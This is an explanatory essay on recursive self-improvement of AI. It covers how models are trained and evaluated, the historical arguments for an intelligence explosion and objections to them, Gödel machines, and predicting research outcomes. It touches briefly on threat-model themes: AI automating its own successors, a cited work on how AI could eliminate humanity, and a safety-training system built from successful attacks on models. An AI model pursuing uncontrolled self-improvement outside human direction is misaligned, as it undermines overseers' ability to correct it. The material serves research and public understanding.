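# Recursive self-improvement of AI through simulated experiments

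## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI systems are improved

Recursive self-improvement means AI improving the process that produces AI, so that each improvement helps to find the next. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the phrase in the 2000s. For decades the idea was a thought experiment. AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones, and people apply the phrase to several different things, some ordinary engineering and some still hypothetical. Telling them apart requires knowing a little about what an AI system consists of and which parts people can change.

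### What an AI system consists of

The core of a current AI system is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers write the network's architecture in code, which specifies the operations in the calculation, their order and their scale. The parameters are the many billions of numbers inside these operations, and nobody sets them by hand.

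A training run sets the network's parameters. The computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In *Understanding AI*, leerob compares this to a program loop that adjusts the numbers a little on each of many passes. In a later stage of training, the network attempts mathematics or coding problems and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the network more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) credits this stage with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics.

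A model is an architecture with its trained parameters. To get extended work out of it, engineers put it inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "agent" only for this combination, so a model that someone runs once is not an agent. The scaffold is readable code, so both a person and the agent can edit it. The parameters have no labels showing what each one does, and in practice the way to improve them is more training.

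An automated improvement process needs an evaluator, the test or scoring method that determines whether a change counts as an improvement. The evaluator may be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a human grader or a second model acting as judge.

All this takes computation, or compute, which developers use in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a given model. Experimental compute goes into test runs that inform the design but don't produce a model for customers. Inference compute goes into running finished models, including those that do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. They found almost no data on what AI companies spend on inference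 for research, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months.

### From an idea to the final training run

Suppose a researcher, human or AI, suspects that a network learns more from the same text if it is trained on the simpler documents first. Training the full-size model twice, with and without the change, would settle the question but is too expensive. So the researcher uses a tiny fraction of the compute to train two small models that differ only in the order of the documents. The researcher then compares their errors on text that neither was trained on, a test that many ideas fail.

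If the new ordering performs better, the researcher repeats the comparison with ten times the compute, then a hundred times, and checks whether the advantage holds, shrinks or grows. The researcher then tests the new ordering together with other promising changes, because two changes that each help can cancel each other out. The ordering goes into the recipe for the final training run only after these tests. That run has no control group, since nobody trains the same giant model without the change to measure how much it helped.

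Every run before the last is a simulated experiment, meaning that it tests a change on a computer in place of building and running the full-scale system with that change.

Software can carry out the whole sequence. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated it for one narrow purpose, training models to resist attempts to elicit harmful answers. The system first collects attacks that succeed against the current model. It then tries combinations of attack data and training method in small pilot runs, each with the same number of examples. A combination with a modest gain and a lot of unused data gets a larger trial. The system uses the best few combinations for full-scale training, then adopts the model with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions properly and do not refuse too much. That model becomes the target of the next round.

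### Measuring efficiency and capability

If the new ordering of documents works, the developer can reach the same capability with less training compute. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

If a model needed 100 units of training compute under an old recipe, and a new recipe produces an equally capable model with 25 units, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Suppose the developer then spends 200 units on a new model with the new recipe. Its effective compute is 200 × 4 = 800 units, the amount the old recipe would have needed to match it. This is eight times the original 100 units, because the developer used twice as much compute and a recipe that was four times as efficient.

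Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates they collect for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the text-prediction stage of small models, to tenfold, for the whole of training. Training compute itself has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With the threefold efficiency gain they use in their own calculation and fourfold growth in training compute, effective compute rises twelvefold a year. Multiplying the two assumes that a better recipe improves efficiency by the same factor at every model size. A single factor is misleading for scale-dependent improvements, which help much more at large training compute than at small.

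Effective compute is an input. Researchers mostly use two measures of the output, which is how capable the models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour time horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes. Cunningham and colleagues regard both measures as flawed but still use the Epoch index. They adopt an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective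 compute grows by a factor of e (roughly 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. At that rate, the eightfold rise in the example would add about 13 or 14 points.

*Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In developers' reports from earlier that year, models already beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but the same models mostly failed at complex debugging.

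### Five things that share the name

In its weakest sense, "recursive self-improvement" covers any AI that assists AI research. AISI has a separate term for this, "AI R&D automation", and notes that it could create a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. The weak sense is too broad, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology in history has contributed to its own improvement, as steel did when it was used to make better tools for making steel.

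A system can modify itself without getting better at anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015, in which self-modification alone is the lowest level. The example is the polymorphic virus, malicious software that keeps altering its own code without becoming more capable.

Much of the current research called recursive self-improvement uses a fixed procedure to make improvements. Yampolskiy's example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the best. He calls this "weak" recursive self-improvement and expects diminishing returns from it. The safety system described above also uses a fixed procedure. Zheng and colleagues say they use "recursive" in a bounded sense, because the search procedure and the evaluation stay the same from round to round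 and only the target model changes. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) ranks several published methods lower for the same reason. They carry revised tools or skills from one stage to the next, but the updater that revises them does not change. The gains from a fixed procedure may well be real, but the procedure does not get better at finding improvements.

Improvement of the improving procedure removes that restriction. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the distinction a compact form. They use the name "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and write one step of improvement as

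X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement at version k, I is the improver and Φ is the feedback it works from. Under a fixed procedure, I is the same at every k. Recursion in the strict sense requires that the improver itself be among the things that change, and change for the better. A rise in the agent's ability at ordinary tasks does not establish this, as Liu and colleagues stress, since an unchanged improver can go on turning out better agents for some time.

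*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots and other machines that act in the world, proposes testing whether a revised improver helps by comparing it with a control that keeps the initial improver while the rest of the system goes on improving. If the version with the revised improver does better on the same budget, the revision contributed something. Few published numbers come from a comparison of this kind. OpenAI, for instance, reports an "RSI Index" on which its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese-language primer, objects that the index measures whether a model can take part in AI development, by fixing research systems, tuning training recipes or running experiments. The score doesn't show whether an improved system is also better at producing the next improvement.

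The two most prominent recent definitions of recursive self-improvement require full automation. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". AISI likewise reports that the term often means automation with no need for human intervention. The definition at the start of this section depends instead on whether the work compounds. A research process can be fully automated without compounding, and it can compound while people still do some of the work.

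### Why full automation need not bring acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up while compute and human labour are held fixed. An intelligence explosion is a very large rise in AI capability in a short time, caused by AI improving AI. (Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.) An explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

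At a hypothetical company with a fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research, and the first improvement takes ten months. Each improvement multiplies algorithmic efficiency by the same factor and makes the AI researchers 10% more productive, but it also uses up an easy idea, so the next improvement takes 20% more work. The second improvement then takes 10 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 10.9 months, and the tenth takes about 22, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

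With the two percentages swapped, the second improvement takes about 9.2 months and the tenth about 4.6, which is self-sustaining acceleration. The waiting times add up to 120 months, so on paper infinitely many improvements fit into ten years. Modest-looking percentages can therefore produce an explosion in the strict sense. However, the percentages may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level chip program that already runs at 50% efficiency. Its efficiency can double only once, so progress that depends on such components is fast for a short time and then stalls.

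Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration does not imply that human labour has fallen to zero, only that it stays constant. A company with the same two hundred researchers year after year could see its progress accelerate if their AI tools improved fast enough.

### Three hard cases

A program can be applied to itself and gain from it without any recursive self-improvement in the sense used here. Compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions for a processor, are an example, because many of them can compile themselves. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster code. The old compiler translates it, and the result produces fast code but itself runs slowly. This new compiler then translates its own source, and the resulting version runs fast too. A third pass yields the same program as the second, so the improvement stops. Finding a better compiler depends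 on the programmer's ideas, and the faster compiler doesn't help with those beyond saving the programmer some waiting time.

Some agents rewrite their scaffold while their parameters stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one such system, STOP, which edits the program around a language model but not the model itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats a similar coding agent as a case of persistent modification, which it distinguishes from changes to the procedures that produce later updates. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on whether the rewritten code includes the part that writes and selects the next rewrite, and whether that part then works better. If both are true, the agent qualifies despite its fixed parameters, though probably in a limited form, because a new scaffold can give the model better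 notes, more attempts and stricter checks, but every idea still comes from the same model.

Only the last case, in which a company's staff use its model to build the next one, exists on a large scale. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The model's parameters do not change while it works, and its successor comes from a separate training run that people decide on. This does not meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but it is a partial form under the definition used here, provided that each model makes the company better at producing the next. Code output alone cannot show that, because more code does not necessarily mean more capable models, so the model's contribution has to be measured separately.

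### What the "self" is

The compiler is a program, the scaffold-writing agent is a program plus a model, and the company is a few thousand people with many chips. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The agents in a large team usually run on the same trained model, so a closed loop of them lacks variety, and he compares the likely result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Something outside the loop has to supply a signal. He also describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before the papers were public. Human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They did not take in feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly stopped producing results.

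*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how recursive improvement can run through a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, without one AI rewriting itself. On this view, the "self" is the whole process that produces AI systems, which seems right. Salvaggio's experiment is then strong evidence against the idea that agents could have run the entire process on their own in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence against recursive improvement by the process as a whole, where people were still choosing the questions. The microphone comparison is also incomplete, because a loudspeaker returns only what went into it, while a training run can produce new information by contradicting the prediction of the model that proposed it.

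Simon Lermen would object to such a broad definition. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, he reserves the term for a system that modifies itself directly, with insight into its own workings and fast feedback. He argues that an AI researcher faced with a black box might realise that its working memory is too small for research and still have no idea how to enlarge it. He is right that the two processes would behave differently, and the one with insight would presumably be much faster. But improvements can still compound without insight, as long as the system can try a change, test it and keep what works, though this takes more test runs.

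## The argument that AI can improve itself inside a computer

A system that tests changes to AI and keeps the ones that work might continue improving AI without any experiments outside the data centre. The argument for this depends on five premises.

1. Designing AI is intellectual work that a capable enough AI can do.
2. Experiments on AI are computations, so they need no laboratory, patients or factory.
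3. What researchers learn in such experiments holds for the next full-scale system.
4. A better system is better at finding the next improvement.
5. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the ability to find them grows.

If the first three premises are true, AI can do the whole of AI research in software. The fourth makes the process recursive, because each gain helps to find the next, and the fifth keeps it from slowing down. If the fifth is false, AI would still improve AI, but progress would slow, as it did for the company in the earlier example, whose tenth improvement took more than twice as long as its first. If the third is false, the system could become excellent at improving small test models while full-scale models barely improve.

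Four writers developed the argument between 1962 and 2014. None of them defended all five premises, and in the early versions the self-improvement did not take place inside a computer.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Premise 1 is then true of it by definition, and premise 4 comes from repeating the step, with each better machine designing an even better one. Good assumed premise 5 without arguing for it.

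Good (1962) had offered something like a reason for it three years earlier. He pointed out that only a million years of evolution took place in human form, and suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more than that. Engineers could then educate the machine, explain its own design to it and have it design a larger and much more economical successor. Good's loop therefore needs a factory to build the larger machine, and it doesn't use premises 2 and 3.

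Yudkowsky's first version also depended on hardware. In a 1996 article quoted in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), he supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once human-level AIs do that work, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. But every doubling needs new chips, and a chip factory takes just as long to build when its designers think faster. Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument from hardware trends.

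The idea of a "seed AI" moved the loop into software. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky recalls coining the term in 1998. A seed AI is a program with general problem-solving ability slightly above the human level, which starts designing better AIs. By the time of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated premise 5 as an open question. He wrote that the key issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to develop faster computers or better algorithms. He wanted each side to write its position as a return-on-investment curve, so that people could use the historical record to rule some curves out. That record included human evolution, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors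 on a chip) and the progress of chess programs.

Yudkowsky's own reading of human evolution favours premise 5. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, and he infers that extra brain size became more and more useful as the brain's "software" improved. This is rather weak evidence about AI research. A larger brain helped its owner survive and have children, but the owner did not design the next brain, so we can learn little from fossils about whether better designers find better designs fast enough.

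The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a proof by induction. The proof starts with the first system more intelligent than any human, and assumes that this system and each of its successors can build a system more intelligent than itself by some ratio δ. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the number of generations needed is the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last (δ = 1.1), 49 generations are enough.

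The induction depends on the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It combines premises 4 and 5, because the successor has to be a better designer, and better by a large enough margin. Chalmers gives an example of how it could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continues forever, each generation is still a better designer than the one before, as premise 4 requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21% (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

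Chalmers defends premise 1 by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy what it does. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should manage it faster. He also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works for any ability if having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and programming is his main candidate. Whether an explosion in programming ability would also increase the ability to do science or make peace is a separate question. He does not treat experiments separately. He counts shortages of energy or money as "defeaters", his term for whatever stops a system from using a capacity it has.

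Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the argument into a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Premises 1 and 4 concern O, which rises as the AI takes over its own improvement. Premise 5 concerns R. If O grows in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. If R instead falls as 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports an example from Bostrom in which intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

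Bostrom let R fall because he supposed that the capacity of computer systems had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Steady doubling means that dI/dt is proportional to I, so if O is constant, R must have been falling as 1/I. Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going by using vastly more labour and capital. Transistor counts also do not measure intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

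These objections remove Bostrom's evidence for the explosive version, though they don't show that R must rise for AI research. His other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were no stronger. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of online notes on the chapter, finds the case for a fast takeoff weak because gains from idle hardware and unread text come only once. The ratio also leaves premises 2 and 3 implicit. A delayed shipment of chips, a misleading small experiment and a real shortage of ideas would all raise R, although they need different remedies.

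### Real experiments in software

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against this view in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his site The Technium. The title is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, or go from the record of nuclear fission experiments to working fusion in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In his view, the missing data have to come from experiments, and those on living things take months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He added that simulating the cell would not avoid this delay, because researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

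All of that seems right about cells. A program can model a drug, a liver and a patient, but the model may be wrong in ways that only testing on real patients can reveal, so a drug trial cannot take place in software.

An experiment on AI can take place entirely inside a computer and still be as real as a drug trial. When a researcher trains a small neural network to test a new ordering of documents, the small network is an actual neural network, not a simulation of one, and its errors are real errors. The experiment is a stand-in only in that it is smaller, and usually shorter, than the training it is meant to inform. Premise 3 concerns whether small networks are a good guide to large ones.

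Kelly's objection therefore applies to an AI that tries to design a better successor by thought alone, but much less to one that runs experiments. His point about calendar time still holds in a milder form. Training even a small model takes hours or days on chips that other experiments could use, and an AI that thinks faster does not shorten the run unless it also finds a more efficient way to train.

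Premise 2 also covers only abilities that a program can test. Software can check whether a model's code runs or its proof is valid, but finding out whether a model designs good drugs or steers a robot safely across a wet floor eventually requires physical tests. AI research produces programs and trained models, so software can test most of it.

An AI cannot improve its hardware entirely inside a computer. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires mining materials, constructing plants, building capital equipment, and generating and distributing large amounts of energy. An AI might design a better chip or power station in software, but people or machines still have to build it, and Thorstad doubts that all of these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. So the argument applies at most to improvement on the chips and electricity a developer already has. That improvement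 could still be large, since better training recipes have already greatly reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2. But the industry was adding chips throughout that period, and it used some of them in the experiments that found the savings.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes it at length and answers it almost line by line. Chollet mainly argues that intelligence belongs to a larger system of body, environment and culture, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He also argues that if the brain were what limits achievement, people with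 exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they don't.

He also invokes the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes universes without any patterns, unlike the one we live in. He illustrates this with two methods for predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a probability of 73%. The second, Laplace's rule, starts at 50%, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule predicts nearly as well as the first method after a couple of hundred flips. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule still does well, while the first method is useless. Neither beats chance when averaged over every possible sequence. But in a world with biased coins, Laplace's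 rule is the more general method, and Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same sense.

People with high IQs differ very little from other people compared with the differences that are possible between minds. The failure of even the brightest chimpanzees to build a rocket did not show that humans couldn't. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from the rules of Go and surpassed all human play in three days by playing against itself. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same for scientific investigation. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero had a perfect evaluator inside the computer for every game. Scientific investigation has no such evaluator, and AI research has only a partial one.

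Chollet's claim about surroundings may well be true, but it may not weaken premise 1 much. An AI researcher's surroundings are code, papers, test results and other researchers' messages, and software can access nearly all of them. The experiment Salvaggio described is stronger evidence against premise 1, but it does not show that no AI could do the work.

Chollet's stronger argument is about bottlenecks. In *François Chollet*, a clip from the AI Podcast, he accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His essay goes further and asserts that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress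 might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be startling if brains were not a bottleneck. By contrast, he thinks that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

Thorstad gives a way to test such guesses. If one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. By the same reasoning, thinking a thousand times faster can make research fifty times faster only if at most about 2% of a project's time goes on things that faster thought doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. If the share is 20%, research can become at most five times faster, however fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky argues that the sped-up researchers would get around this by choosing smaller experiments, which finish sooner and use less computing power. That is sensible, but it makes his estimate depend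 on premise 3, because smaller experiments save time only if their results hold at full scale.

### People who cannot make themselves smarter

In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that people cannot make themselves more intelligent by being intelligent, and asks why a program should be able to. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang's view that an intelligence explosion looks "less plausible" the more one scrutinizes its implicit assumptions.

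Chalmers had drawn a distinction eleven years earlier that supports a reply. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, he observes, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. A learning algorithm is extendible because its designers can change it or extend the training, then try again. Developers can also train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare them, an experiment people cannot run on their own brains because they have no copies of them.

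The comparison with people best fits a model that tries to make itself smarter by editing its parameters directly. A model that helps to train a successor can work by trial and error instead. Chalmers would partly agree with Chiang, because he thinks that copying a brain into a computer would not be an extendible method either. Making the copy more exact would not make it smarter.

Chiang also holds that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization as a whole and not in individuals, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay written in response to him. Chollet says much the same. If the "self" is the whole process that produces AI, this claim describes the starting point more than it raises an objection. The important question is how much of civilization that process would still need once AI did the research. Yudkowsky expects it to need very little, partly because people's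 efforts combine so poorly. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online under four strong players. But AI development, unlike chess, needs a supply of physical goods, so a developer that replaces its committee of researchers with AI would still depend on mines, chip factories and power stations.

### Whether better systems are better designers

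Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claims about intelligence growth, particularly Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability explains why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

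Thorstad has two objections to this. First, it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that large returns continue. Second, it treats intelligence and the ability to design things as the same. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can in principle answer the second objection by arguing from design ability alone. But Thorstad points out that the example then no longer works, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

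Today's models can do some AI development tasks, so premise 4 no longer depends on Turing's argument. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's index of such tasks, which supports premise 4 for the kinds of tasks the index covers. The result is weaker evidence that models can choose which questions to pursue, and people still do much of that work. It also doesn't answer Thorstad's first objection, because a better designer may face harder problems.

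Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and each later one takes longer to catch. Better anglers would still face this difficulty because it comes from the fish that remain. This is a good reason to expect research to get harder, but it doesn't show that premise 5 is false. For that, research would have to get harder faster than researchers improve. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity.

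Premises 3 and 5 are empirical, so they can't be settled by a definition of intelligence or by facts about what computers can do in principle. To learn whether a training method that works best in a small model also works best in one ten thousand times larger, researchers have to train models at several sizes and compare the results. To learn whether doubling the research effort doubles the rate of useful discoveries, they have to measure how much research each further gain in efficiency requires, and how much of that research the latest models can do.

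## Judging a change by proof or prediction

A developer can test a change to an AI system inside a computer, without building the full-scale system, in four ways. They can prove that the change helps, predict its effect from a description, try it on a small model, or let the changed system practise in a simulated world and see whether it improves. Small runs and simulated practice take time and compute. Proof and prediction don't require running the changed system, so if they worked well enough, AI researchers who think faster would no longer have to wait for experiments. For the new ordering of training documents, a proof would derive the lower error from stated assumptions, while a person or program would predict the ordering's effect from the results of similar changes.

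### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The program has two parts. A problem solver, which may be poor at first, works on the machine's tasks. A proof searcher runs alongside it and starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

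The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs line by line. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code. A checking instruction then tests whether the last line of the proof states that

u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(carry on with the present code)

where u is expected utility. If it does, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, so this is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

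Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. The proof also covers the further changes that the rewritten machine will make. Schmidhuber concludes that every such rewrite is globally optimal relative to the chosen utility function, provided that the axioms are consistent.

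Some of these proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so the searcher can prove it worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly.

### Why proof fails for neural networks

A small part of AI development resembles that example. If a developer can prove that a new chip program computes exactly the same results as the old one, and timing it shows that it is faster, they can decide to use it without training a model. But most changes to a neural network are meant to alter what it computes, and proving that such a change is an improvement is very hard.

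It is hard to prove that a change will improve an AI, partly because the necessary axioms are lacking. For example, whether a network learns more when it sees simple documents first depends on regularities in human writing and on the tasks people will later give the network, and nobody can write these down as axioms. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty, since the axioms can specify only that the environment follows one of a set of probability distributions, but the proof is then only as reliable as the choice of that set.

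The other reason is that no known general shortcut gives a network's final error without training it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output, and his machine has an instruction that turns an observation of its own memory into a theorem. A Gödel machine could therefore train a small network and use the result in a proof. But then most of the evidence would come from the experiment, and the proof would need a further axiom connecting small networks to large ones. That axiom is the third premise of the argument for self-improvement inside a computer, and it is the premise in doubt.

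Even when a proof exists, finding it can take impractically long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the time, so the search may take 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's optimality result for the searcher leaves out this factor because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, though he expects the machine to reduce it by rewriting the searcher. Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but they would not supply the missing axioms.

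Even in principle, the Gödel machine also has to ignore some real improvements because, as Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong about AI research, where people regularly adopt changes without proof that they help, because the changes did well in tests. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that practical implementations of the Gödel machine did not yet exist. Later agents that rewrite their own code mostly rely on tests instead of proofs.

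### Predicting the score of an untrained network

A prediction can be useful without being certain, because it can help a researcher who can run only a few experiments test the better candidates first. Early predictors estimated how accurately a neural network would classify images, given only its architecture and some information about the images. In *TAPAS*, Istrate, Scheidegger and Mariani (2018) reported a predictor that could assess more than 100 architectures per second on one GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. They then trained the best architectures it found, one of which correctly classified 93.67% of images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

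According to *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023), TAPAS and a similar program, Peephole, turned each layer of an architecture into a list of numbers, and a separate neural network predicted the architecture's accuracy from these lists. This network first had to learn from many already-trained architectures, so the method moved much of the computation to an earlier stage. Such predictors also usually work only for the family of designs they learned from. *GENNAPE* (2022) points out that each new family requires a new predictor and a new set of networks trained from scratch.

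Some methods predict a network's performance without fully training it. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) compared 31 techniques, including some that train a network briefly and extrapolate its progress, and some that measure it quickly before training. Certain combinations of techniques predicted performance better than any single family did. But all 31 techniques rank architectures, and architecture is only one of the things AI researchers change.

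### Asking a language model which idea will work

Language models can read a description of almost any research idea, so they might predict a much wider range of results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this. Each question gives a research goal and two ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to produce forbidden answers, and asks which performs better on most of a set of tests. The ideas and results came from papers at leading AI conferences, with each pair drawn from the results of a single paper so that differences in experimental set-up would not decide the winner.

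They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a search tool that found and summarised earlier papers. The system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as chance, even with the same search tool.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers in language processing on 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). When Wen and colleagues looked back and counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the researchers got 27 right, two fewer than the system.

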